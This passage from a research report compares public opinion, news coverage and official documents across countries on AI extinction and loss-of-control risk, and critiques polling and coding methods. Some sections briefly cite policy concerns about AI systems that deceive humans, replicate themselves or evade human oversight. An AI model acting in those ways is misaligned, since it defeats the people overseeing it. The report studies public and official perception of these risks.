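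Polls that measure hope and worry about AI separately find that they often go together, so people in an optimistic country may still be worried. *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, uses data that the polling company Ipsos gathered in more than 30 countries. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 to 59 percent. The share who agreed that these products made them nervous also rose, to 52 percent. The next wave, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people.

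In the AI Index data, nervousness rose more in India than in any other country, by 14 points in a single year, while excitement rose by only two. The rise in nervousness is larger than the 11-point gap between the Western and other countries in Pew's poll. Deep cultural attitudes seldom change so quickly, so a country's level of worry in one year may not reflect its culture.

Fear for jobs is widespread in all 29 countries that the International Social Survey Programme, a network of research institutes, covered. Between late 2022 and early 2026, it asked about 42,000 adults how worried they were that within ten years machines, computer programs and AI "will take over many of the jobs done by humans". *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about 60 percent were worried in the average country. The Philippines had the highest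 share at 82 percent, while the United States had 68 percent and Finland was near the bottom at 43 percent. Filipinos were also the most uneasy about driverless cars and surgery by robots.

Bautista and colleagues estimated that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in these answers. The rest is variation among people within the same country, so knowing a person's nationality does little to predict that person's answer. Countries still differ, however. With a share of 6 percent and an average of 60 percent worried, the usual formula for such models would put about two-thirds of countries between 49 and 70 percent.

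### Extinction and loss of control

The Public First poll comes closest to an international measure of fear about loss of control. Slightly more than a third of respondents included AI development among their biggest concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. GZERO Media reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears about the technology, along with job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The article gives country-level results only for views on AI's effect on society, so it doesn't show whether Nigerians fear losing control less than Americans do. It also doesn't quote the question, and people who say that AI might take control could mean a machine that nobody can switch off or just software that makes too many decisions.

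YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9 to 16 percent in each country included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent chose nuclear war. On the uptake reading, fear of extinction from AI is both prominent among Westerners and unique to the West. The results undermine the first part, but they can't show whether the second is true because the poll covered no country outside the West.

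The YouGov question measures how prominent AI is among the threats people think of, and asking whether they agree with a statement about AI risk can give a very different impression. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters endorsed the extinction statement, yet two years later at most 16 percent of Americans put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. These results are compatible even if opinion did not change in between, because a voter can want governments to guard against AI and still think nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely to kill everyone. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that existential risks worried fewer Americans than misinformation, job losses and data privacy did. AI researchers gave a similar ordering.

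People outside the West also raise the fear of extinction themselves. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes interviews that Gallup held with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025 while designing its poll. The interviewers asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. One South African businessman was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his fifteenth employee, but he worried about jobs in South Africa and added, "This thing is gonna kill us". He thought AI would know people's weaknesses because it knew how they think. One interview can't show how common this view is.

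Most of these polls also predate the public warnings of September 2026. That month, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain. If the warnings got more attention in some countries than others, the differences in worry between countries may have changed since.

### Students at two Chinese universities

Critics often cite China as the main counterexample to Western alarm, but it was not among the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, the Public First poll or the International Social Survey Programme's data. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, provide the most detailed evidence on how Chinese people see extinction risk. On April 18–20, 2024, they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and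 paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. The table compares the students' answers with American polls that Corvino and Li chose, most of them from about a year earlier.

| Subject | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 35% see more benefits than drawbacks |
| Pausing large AI systems for six months | 35% support, 43% oppose | 51–61% support, 19–25% oppose |
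| Government regulation of AI | 85% support | 55–82% support, depending on the poll |
| Effects of AI on one's own life | 49% have little or no worry | 72% have little or no worry |
| AI will become more intelligent than humans | 50% agree | 67% find it at least moderately likely |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% find extinction very or somewhat likely |
| AI's rank among possible causes of extinction | Last | Last |

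Students also ranked the risks of AI by how concerning they found them. Surveillance and loss of privacy came first, misinformation second and existential risk third, ahead of political tension, inequality and bias. Existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices. The students considered AI less likely to end humanity than nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, which put it last among the causes of extinction. But when they compared only the dangers of AI, they were more concerned about extinction than about several of the present-day harms that critics want to put first.

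About 61 percent of the students thought AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26 percent thought it would. Together with the support for regulation, this suggests that the students cared about safety despite their optimism.

Corvino and Li conclude that the Chinese students worry less about the existential threat than people in Europe and the United States. But the extinction polls they used were all American, so the claim about Europe is unsupported. The comparison with Americans is also weak because it sets students at elite universities against whole adult populations. Harvard undergraduates were about thirty percentage points less likely than American voters to agree with the extinction statement, and the table shows a similar gap between Chinese students (17 percent) and American adults (44 percent). Students in both countries may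 just be less alarmed than other adults.

The questions differ as well. Corvino and Li's question about the threat to humanity closely follows the wording of an American YouGov poll, but they report how many students agreed or disagreed, while YouGov reports how likely people thought extinction was. Another American survey, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years and got lower estimates than YouGov did. The size of the gap between the two countries therefore depends on which American poll one uses.

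Corvino and Li took one question word for word from the Rethink Priorities survey, about AI's effects on people's own lives. The Chinese students were more worried than the Americans on this question. A fifth of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer, so this result is not conclusive either, but the best-matched question does not support the idea that Chinese respondents are generally less worried.

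Political caution might also have influenced the answers. To be paid, the students gave their IDs on WeChat, a messaging service that the Chinese state can monitor. Corvino and Li note that the answers on regulation and cooperation with the United States matched government policy. But the students chose surveillance as their greatest concern more often than anything else, an unlikely answer from people trying to please the authorities. The question about extinction was also much less political than the one about regulation.

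In a second Chinese survey, support for caution varied widely with the proposal. The Center for Long-Term AI, a research organization in Beijing, found that 27 percent of Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 6 percent supported pausing all research on large models. But 91 percent wanted every large model used in social services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Reporting only the first two figures would make the Chinese public seem much less cautious than the third suggests.

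### Why the answers are hard to compare

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally into Chinese, so they used a phrase meaning "frontier AI". That phrase is more familiar, but it could suggest today's best products rather than a technology that transforms society. The usual Chinese term for existential risk is also imported, and many people may never have heard it.

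People also understand "AI" in different ways. Most of Gallup's test interviewees thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Defining AI abstractly, as doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup replaced this definition with a list of common uses and the names of tools familiar in each country. Pew had told its respondents that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", though it gave speech and picture recognition as examples. An Indian who pictured a chatbot and a German who pictured a factory robot would have been giving opinions about different technologies.

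The choice of sample can have an even larger effect. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, 14 percent of Indians had heard a lot about AI and 35 percent had heard nothing. Yet Stanford HAI reports that more than 80 percent of employees in India and Nigeria use AI at work at least semiregularly. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) likewise found more AI training and literacy in emerging economies than in advanced ones. These results are hard to reconcile unless the samples represent different people. Employee surveys leave out much of the rural and informal workforce, and online surveys leave out everyone without internet access.

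Such omissions probably make poorer countries look more enthusiastic than they are. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. An online sample in a country where many people rarely use the internet will contain too many of these enthusiasts. The same method would distort results less in Sweden, where almost everyone is online.

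Polls also differ in how they treat people who know little about AI. Pew included them in its percentages even if they gave no answer, so India's 19 percent "more concerned" is a share of all adults, a quarter of whom expressed no view. Among Indians who did answer, 26 percent were more concerned. Excluding people who gave no answer in every country narrows the gap between the Western and non-Western averages from about 11 points to 8. Gallup doesn't ask people who have never heard of AI about their attitudes to it, but many of those it does ask have never used the technology. On average, 57 percent of people in the 37 countries had never used it, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026).

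Even within one country, survey results depend on which answers are offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. In Pew's latest survey, 37 percent did so, and only 9 percent were mainly excited. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so the direction of American opinion is clear. But when surveys in different countries offer different answers, someone comparing their percentages could easily mistake a difference in survey design for a difference between countries.

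Response style can distort a comparison even when the questions and samples match. In the Ipsos data, Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement with statements about AI, including those expressing excitement and those expressing nervousness. Japanese respondents may care less about AI than others do, or they may be less willing to agree with survey statements of any kind. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

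Suppose two countries rate several risks of AI on a scale from 1, "not at all worried", to 5, "extremely worried", with these average scores:

| | All risks | Extinction | Extinction relative to all risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Country B | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |

Country A's raw score for worry about extinction is 0.8 points higher than country B's. But people in B rate extinction above their average for all risks, while people in A rate it below theirs, so B is more worried in relative terms. If people in A simply tend to choose high numbers, the relative scores are the better measure. If they really are more worried about everything, subtracting their average removes some of the worry the poll was meant to measure.

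Response style could also account for only part of the 1.2 points by which A's overall average exceeds B's. If it raises all of A's scores equally, A is still more worried about extinction when the effect is smaller than 0.8 points, and B is more worried when it is larger. Choosing between the rankings therefore requires an estimate of the size of that effect, which neither set of scores provides. Relative scores are still useful for measuring salience, since they show which risks stand out within a country, but they can't show which country's people believe more strongly that extinction could happen.

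Subtraction also corrects only for habits that move every score up or down. If people in B avoid the ends of the scale, all their scores will lie close to 3, and the difference of 0.2 may reflect a stronger preference than it would in A.

Tests of measurement equivalence would help show whether worry about AI can be compared across countries. They require asking several questions about the same attitude in every country, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction, how much this worries people, and how much governments should spend to prevent it. Researchers first check that the answers go together in each country, as they should if the questions measure a single attitude. They then check that a given increase in the underlying worry changes each answer by the same amount everywhere. Finally, they check that people with the same underlying worry give the same average answers in every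 country, which must be true before national averages can safely be compared. If the spending question failed this last check in one country, low support for spending there might reflect a dislike of public spending rather than doubt about the danger.

However, if people in one country raise their answers to every question by the same amount, the tests cannot distinguish this from greater worry. Pollsters can guard against this by including opposing statements, such as "AI could end humanity" and "AI could never end humanity", so that someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

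This kind of test requires more than one question, but Pew compared countries on a single question about concern, and YouGov on a single question about extinction. Bautista and colleagues measure how much countries differ, but not whether the questions mean the same thing in each. Gallup interviewed people about how they understood its questions, but 48 people in four countries were too few to establish statistical equivalence. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that AI polling generally makes too little use of validated measures, and described the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in it. None of the polls described here has therefore established that a question about extinction measures the same belief in different countries. Gallup is extending its survey to more than 140 countries and plans to check whether its definition of AI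 produces comparable answers, but its questions cover awareness, use, feelings, expected impact and trust in AI's accuracy, not extinction.

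## News coverage: how often extinction and loss of control are reported

The amount of news coverage of extinction measures how prominent the topic is in the media. It is weaker evidence of belief, since an editor may run a story about the end of humanity because it attracts readers, and a column that mocks the idea still mentions it.

### The 27-country count

The widest count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos. They collected about 1.2 million links to articles from 27 countries and retrieved the text of 42,853, of which 16,312 described at least one negative impact of AI. They sorted a sample by hand into categories of risk, and a language model then labelled the rest.

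Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the articles that mentioned negative impacts, or roughly 1,180 articles. The share was about 9 percent in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa. Africa's low share fits the idea that extinction is a Western concern, but North America's fits it badly, since it is below the overall average even though most of the best-known warnings come from the United States. The Middle East's share also fits the idea badly, since it is close to Europe's.

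These percentages leave out articles that reported no harm, which can change how the regions rank. For example, if 60 percent of AI articles in region A and 40 percent in region B report some harm, and existential risk appears in 6 percent of A's harm articles and 8 percent of B's, then B ranks higher on the team's measure. But existential risk appears in 3.6 percent of all AI articles in A and only 3.2 percent in B. In the real data, existential risk appeared in just under 3 percent of all the articles retrieved.

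The team also retrieved less than 4% of the articles it had links to, and paywalls blocked many of the others. All the articles were in English. That covers the national press in Britain or Australia, but in a country like Germany only a few outlets publish in English, and they write largely for foreigners. The European figure may therefore be a poor guide to what most Europeans read.

### How classification errors can create a gap

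The language model also made mistakes. Researchers usually describe such mistakes with two numbers. *Recall* is the share of true cases that a classifier finds, and *precision* is the share of its positive labels that are correct. A classifier that labelled every article "existential risk" would have perfect recall and very poor precision. The *F1 score* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

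The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. The *macro F1 score* is the plain average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The macro F1 score in the 27-country study was only 0.60, but the model did much better on existential risks, with a recall of 0.95, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.84. The test included 38 true cases of existential risk, and the scores imply that the model found 36 of them, missed two, and wrongly put about twelve other items in the category.

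False positives matter a great deal when a subject is rare. Let *p* be the true share of articles about existential risk, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of all other articles that wrongly get the label. The share that researchers observe is then

observed share = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the true cases that the classifier finds, and the second is its false alarms. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so almost the whole of *f* is added to the result. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the study:

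| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| True share (*p*) | 6% | 6% |
| Recall (*r*) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| False-positive rate (*f*) | 2% | 4% |
| True cases found (*rp*) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| False alarms (*f*(1 − *p*)) | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Observed share | 6.1% | 8.0% |

The two regions report existential risk equally often, yet region B appears to be almost two points ahead. The gap between Europe and North America in the actual study is only slightly larger, at 2.3 points.

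A rough correction multiplies each observed share by the model's precision in the study (0.75) and divides it by its recall (0.95). The overall share falls from 7.2 to 5.7 percent, Europe's from 9.0 to 7.1 percent and North America's from 6.7 to 5.3 percent, which narrows the gap between the two regions from 2.3 to 1.8 percentage points. This assumes that precision and recall were the same in every region. It also assumes that existential risks were about as common in the test sample as in the full set of articles, because precision falls when true cases are rarer.

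Errors alone could produce the gap only if the false-positive rate were about 4.2 percent in Europe and 1.8 percent in North America. That could happen if, for example, the model mistook European articles about "systemic risk" and "unacceptable risk", two terms from EU law, for articles about catastrophe. There is no evidence that it did, but 38 test cases across 27 countries are too few to show whether the model was equally accurate everywhere.

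In the paper's appendix, the model's instructions define "existential_threats" with text from another category, about unequal access, fairness and transparency. The human coders had the correct definition. This may be only a copying error in the appendix. If the model did receive the wrong definition, its high recall suggests that it relied on the category's name, though some of the false positives could be articles about inequality.

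The regional ranking is therefore weak evidence of differences between the West and other regions. The evidence for the low overall level is stronger. The model's recall was 0.95, so even if it made no false-positive errors, the true share would be only 7.6 percent. Existential risk was a minor subject in this sample, including in its Western part.

### The six-country study

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses broader categories and fewer countries than the 27-country study. It covers 12,385 English-language articles on negative impacts of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model summarized each impact in a sentence and assigned it to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The macro F1 score was 0.90, much higher than in the 27-country study,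 probably in part because seven broad categories are harder to confuse than many narrow ones.

The disadvantage is that extinction has no category of its own. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes, but also unreliable software, decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. People gradually handing decisions over to machines falls under a different category, "human-computer interaction", together with emotional dependence on chatbots. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each kind of risk. An article can count in several columns.

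| Country | Articles | System safety and failures | Human-computer interaction | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 20.1 | 9.2 | 37.4 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| Britain | 2,114 | 18.9 | 10.9 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| India | 1,255 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 15.5 |
| Australia | 561 | 14.4 | 9.3 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 20.5 |
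| Israel | 266 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 25.2 | 35.0 | 25.9 |
| South Africa | 206 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 44.7 | 32.5 | 24.3 |

Coverage of system safety, the category closest to loss of control, is hard to describe as a Western pattern. Australia had the lowest share, just below India's. South Africa gave the most attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm, as critics of extinction talk would expect, but its share for system safety was close to Britain's.

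Estimates from the smaller samples are imprecise. By the usual formula for sampling error, South Africa's 18.4 percent could be about five points too high or too low. The *Daily Maverick* published 72 percent of the South African articles and the *Jerusalem Post* 71 percent of the Israeli ones, so each country's figure mostly reflects one outlet's editorial choices. The American sample includes 123 articles from the Singaporean broadcaster Channel NewsAsia.

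India's low figure may also be partly due to the number of harms its articles mention. The model found an average of 2.6 negative impacts in Indian articles and 3.0 in American ones, and an article that mentions fewer harms has fewer chances to fall into any category. India's share for system safety is 26 percent below the American share. Dividing each share by the average number of impacts, a rough correction, reduces the difference to 15 percent. Articles with more impacts are also more likely to be put in a category by mistake. If the model mislabelled 1 percent of impacts, an article with three impacts would have about a 3 percent chance of this happening.

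Within the United States, Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by political leaning. When right-wing outlets wrote about system safety, they concentrated on dangerous capabilities that might cause mass harm or extinction. Left-wing outlets wrote more about flaws in the systems, such as chatbot safeguards that are easy to break. The team gives examples of this contrast but no counts. Even so, the contrast shows why similar percentages in two countries need not mean similar fears, since one country's articles might be about human extinction and the other's about faulty software.

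Political differences could be as large as national ones. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-wing American outlets, which often complained that AI discriminates against conservatives. That is 16 percentage points above the American average, while the highest and lowest of the six countries are about 10 points apart.

### Caution in North American newspapers

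Even if extinction is rare in the news, the general tone about AI could still differ greatly between regions. Piper and Pearman (2026) tested for such differences in *The Many Morals of AI*, with 8,924 articles about AI from twelve English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to summarize the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted an article as cautionary if any keyword was on a list of thirteen, including "risk", "privacy", "fairness" and "trust".

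North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. However, the list contains no word for extinction or loss of control, so an article about leaked medical records counts the same as one about human extinction. North American coverage of AI was most negative in articles about politics, media, entertainment and law. Articles involving health care, finance or computer chips were generally more positive.

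Piper and Pearman then checked whether North American newspapers are more negative about everything. They added 4,000 articles from the same search that were mainly about other subjects. The models rated 41 percent of the North American ones as negative, compared with 15 to 25 percent in the other regions. Among articles about AI, they rated 33 percent of the North American ones as negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere, so North American newspapers were less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in caution fell from 15.1 to 5.0 points. Middle Eastern outlets were then about as likely as North American ones to draw a cautionary moral, while Chinese outlets remained the least likely.

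This general gloom resembles response style in polls, and adjusting for it may also remove too much. An article that warns about AI will usually be rated negative because of the warning, so comparing only equally negative articles hides part of the difference the study was meant to measure. The sentiment questions in the paper's appendix are also about how an article portrays AI, not how negative it is overall. If Piper and Pearman used the same questions for the comparison articles, those ratings are a doubtful measure of general gloom. The AI-specific part of the gap is probably between 5 and 15 points.

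The two Chinese sources were *China Daily*, a state newspaper aimed largely at foreigners, and the *South China Morning Post* of Hong Kong, which supplied 58 percent of the Chinese articles. Neither is a good guide to what people in mainland China read.

### The press in other languages

Studies of non-English coverage have mostly measured its themes, its tone or who gets to speak. The largest, *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT*, uses a news database's automatic tags to analyse 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The tone tended toward cautious optimism, and the main themes were education, professional roles, governance and social inclusion. Extinction is not among them, but the study selected articles about ChatGPT, which people use mainly in classrooms and offices. A search for articles about superintelligence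 would have found very different themes.

Critical coverage of AI also appears outside the English-language press. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a comparison of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found more nuanced and critical reporting than the usual complaints about AI hype suggest. Such criticism can concern any kind of harm, so the finding doesn't show how often Brazilians read about extinction.

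Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, studied 140,000 Chinese-language articles about AI from 2015 to 2018, comparing *People's Daily Online*, an official outlet, with WeChat. The two were surprisingly similar, since the researchers had expected people on WeChat to challenge the official view. Industry and political actors dominated the discussion there too. If companies and officials do most of the talking, a lack of alarm in Chinese articles may depend more on who could publish than on what readers thought.

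Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, looked specifically for discussions of AI ethics on two Chinese social media platforms and found "vibrant" debate among scholars, people in the industry, journalists and members of the public. This is compatible with the previous search's result, because even a lively debate can be a tiny fraction of everything people write about AI.

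Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work, according to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* A study that counted only extinction stories would miss this scrutiny of present-day harms and make the Chinese press look less critical than it is.

*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* comes closest to a direct test of how coverage of extinction and loss of control differs between countries. The study counted how often newspaper articles in Britain, the United States, China and India expressed particular hopes and fears, and found systematic differences. British and American newspapers put more stress on risks, but a summary of the study gives job loss as the example, so they did not necessarily pay more attention to extinction.

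These findings about the Chinese press support the claim that official and commercial voices have had a large share of Chinese writing about AI. None of them gives a figure for extinction stories that can be compared with the 7.24 percent from the English-language sample.

### Changes over time

Coverage can change quickly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It used a method that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risky situation, from its wording. Warnings took up a much larger share of the later coverage. Of the warnings that mentioned AI, 47 percent included it in the message, while 18 percent used it only to describe the speaker, as in "AI experts warn".

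The researchers also noticed that journalists wrote more often about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they meant. This is a problem for every count of extinction stories, because a reader might take an unexplained "danger" to mean human extinction or job loss, so the article has to be classified by guesswork or left out.

The warnings of September 2026 could have caused another such shift, but the main international counts predate them, as well as the dispute between Chinese state media and the Americans who issued them. Piper and Pearman's articles end in September 2024, and those in both studies by Allaham's team end in October 2024. Piper and Pearman expect regional differences in the morals of AI stories to be fairly stable, because these differences are tied to how negative each region's newspapers are in general. Repeating their count with articles from late 2026 would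 test that prediction, but it would need a separate category for extinction to show whether that fear had spread.

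## Government and company documents: what coding them side by side shows

Governments and AI companies publish laws, strategies, technical standards and safety frameworks. Researchers compare these texts to see which dangers each institution officially recognizes. An official text may differ from what its authors privately think.

### How the comparisons work

A researcher first chooses the documents, and this choice can largely determine the result. A national growth plan and a standard for testing chatbots will mention different dangers even if the same government wrote both. The researcher then defines categories of risk, either by borrowing an existing list or by extracting one from the texts. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) extracted its categories from policies from the European Union, the United States and China.

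A reader then codes the documents by assigning these categories to whole documents or to single passages. Coding passages is slower, but it preserves the wording, so others can check whether two governments mean the same thing by a term. Finally, the researcher counts the codes or grades how closely the passages from different countries agree.

Counting the documents that mention a risk can mislead because a passing reference counts the same as a detailed testing regime. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), most American federal documents that mention a given AI risk cover it in little detail.

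Two people can also code the same passage differently. To measure this, researchers have two coders work separately and calculate their *inter-coder reliability*, often with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each grade 20 percent of items "strong", 70 percent "moderate" and 10 percent "weak". They would agree on 54 percent of items by chance (0.2² + 0.7² + 0.1²). If they agree on 75 percent, kappa is only 0.46, a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

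Language models can code far more text than people can, but the scores they give can vary substantially from one model to another. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) found this when it used five models to compare a British research agenda with nine other policy documents, scoring their similarity from 0 to 5 on fifteen kinds of safety activity. Three human experts scored two of the nine pairs and mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points.

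The largest machine-coded collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map*, covers more than 1,000 documents but is little help in comparing countries. Most of the documents are American, and the initiative warns that its model tends to code documents as covering a risk when they only use governance language.

### American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared American and Chinese texts by hand in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and the technical papers that companies release with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document in its original language. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know how each country presents its priorities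 at home.

The researchers coded 430 passages, using categories from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents at Georgetown University. They added a "dangerous capabilities" category, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. Two of the researchers then graded how much the two countries' views of each risk overlapped.

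| Overlap | Criterion | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Most or all of the material shows the same understanding | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Some shared understanding, with key differences | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Most of the evidence shows different understandings or emphases | Privacy |

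Overlap was therefore at least moderate on every major risk category except privacy. But extinction is not one of the categories, and loss of control is only one part of "dangerous capabilities", where overlap varied widely.

Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong" overlap on weapons of mass destruction. American documents often discuss biological and chemical weapons, and a Chinese standard for generative AI also mentioned them in 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tests models for hazardous chemicals but groups them with gambling and pornography as illegal content. A model could pass a test for forbidden content and still make a weapon easier to build. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet.

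The team found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about loss of control, where AI systems act autonomously, replicate themselves or evade human oversight, but much wider discussion of it in the United States. If loss of control had been a separate category, the team might have graded it "weak" because of this difference in emphasis. The "moderate" grade for dangerous capabilities is therefore better evidence of shared concern about weapons than about loss of control.

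The categories may also bias the comparison toward agreement. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive's early coverage was especially thorough for American federal law. None of the eight risk categories is for content that threatens the political order, a prominent concern in Chinese rules. Comparing documents only on these eight risks can therefore miss a danger that matters mainly to one side.

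The American and Chinese documents also come from different kinds of authors. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85 percent, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, or 48 percent. The sample includes only three American company documents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To a large extent, the study compares the Biden administration with Chinese technology companies, so some of the differences may reflect those between governments and businesses.

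Biden's order dominates the American material, and it is the only source the team cites for the wider American discussion of autonomous AI. Donald Trump repealed it in January 2025, after the team had finished its analysis. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the new administration avoids the word "safety". A later draft of the Chinese standard dropped its reference to chemical and biological weapons, and China published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, too late for the study. The results therefore describe the first half of 2024, and the American emphasis on loss of control may reflect the Biden administration more than the country as a whole.

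Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate inter-coder reliability, relying instead on expertise, spot checks by an editor and discussion of disputed cases. The two graders worked independently before discussing their disagreements, but without a figure for their initial agreement, readers can't tell how many of the eight grades were close calls. If two of the "moderate" grades had gone the other way, the headline finding would have been overlap on five risks out of eight. The team was also looking for topics on which the two countries could cooperate, which may have encouraged generous grading.

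### Expert quotations

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by prominent experts and officials in both countries. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favored statements by government officials and people likely to advise them.

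The results include a warning from scientists at Peking University that if AI set off an intelligence explosion, the default outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked why it should be kind to people who are unkind to other forms of life. US Representative Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction would be too serious to ignore.

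One authentic quotation is enough to show that someone holds a view, so these statements refute the claim that no senior Chinese expert worries about losing control of AI. But to show how common the worry is, a researcher must also know how many experts said something else. Suppose a search finds ten alarmed statements in each of two countries, and experts made 100 public statements about advanced AI in the first country and 1,000 in the second. The two lists of quotations would look equally impressive, but alarmed statements would make up 10 percent of the total in the first country and 1 percent in the second.

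Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Someone who looked for dismissals might have found just as many. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who fear an existential threat as an "influential minority", but they have no count to support either word.

The search terms may also have favored Chinese experts who follow the English-language debate, because the usual Chinese term for existential risk is an import. The search would more easily miss an expert who expressed the same fear in other words.

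One of their sources is an official text that tells companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. This is stronger evidence that Chinese institutions have taken up these concerns than a professor's remark would be. But the text comes from the same generative AI standard that Siddiqui and colleagues coded, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence of official Chinese concern.

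### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements from ten African countries and the African Union, dating from 2023 to 2026. It also codes AI strategies and policy frameworks from the African Union and, presumably, thirteen countries. The introduction mentions twelve countries, but the method section and results table both list thirteen.

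They read each document in full and rated its tone, its emphasis on development and its attention to safety. All the strategies rated high for emphasis on development, as did the speeches from every country except Morocco, which rated medium. Nigeria's government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to become a continental hub. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

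The ratings for safety varied much more:

| Country or body | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
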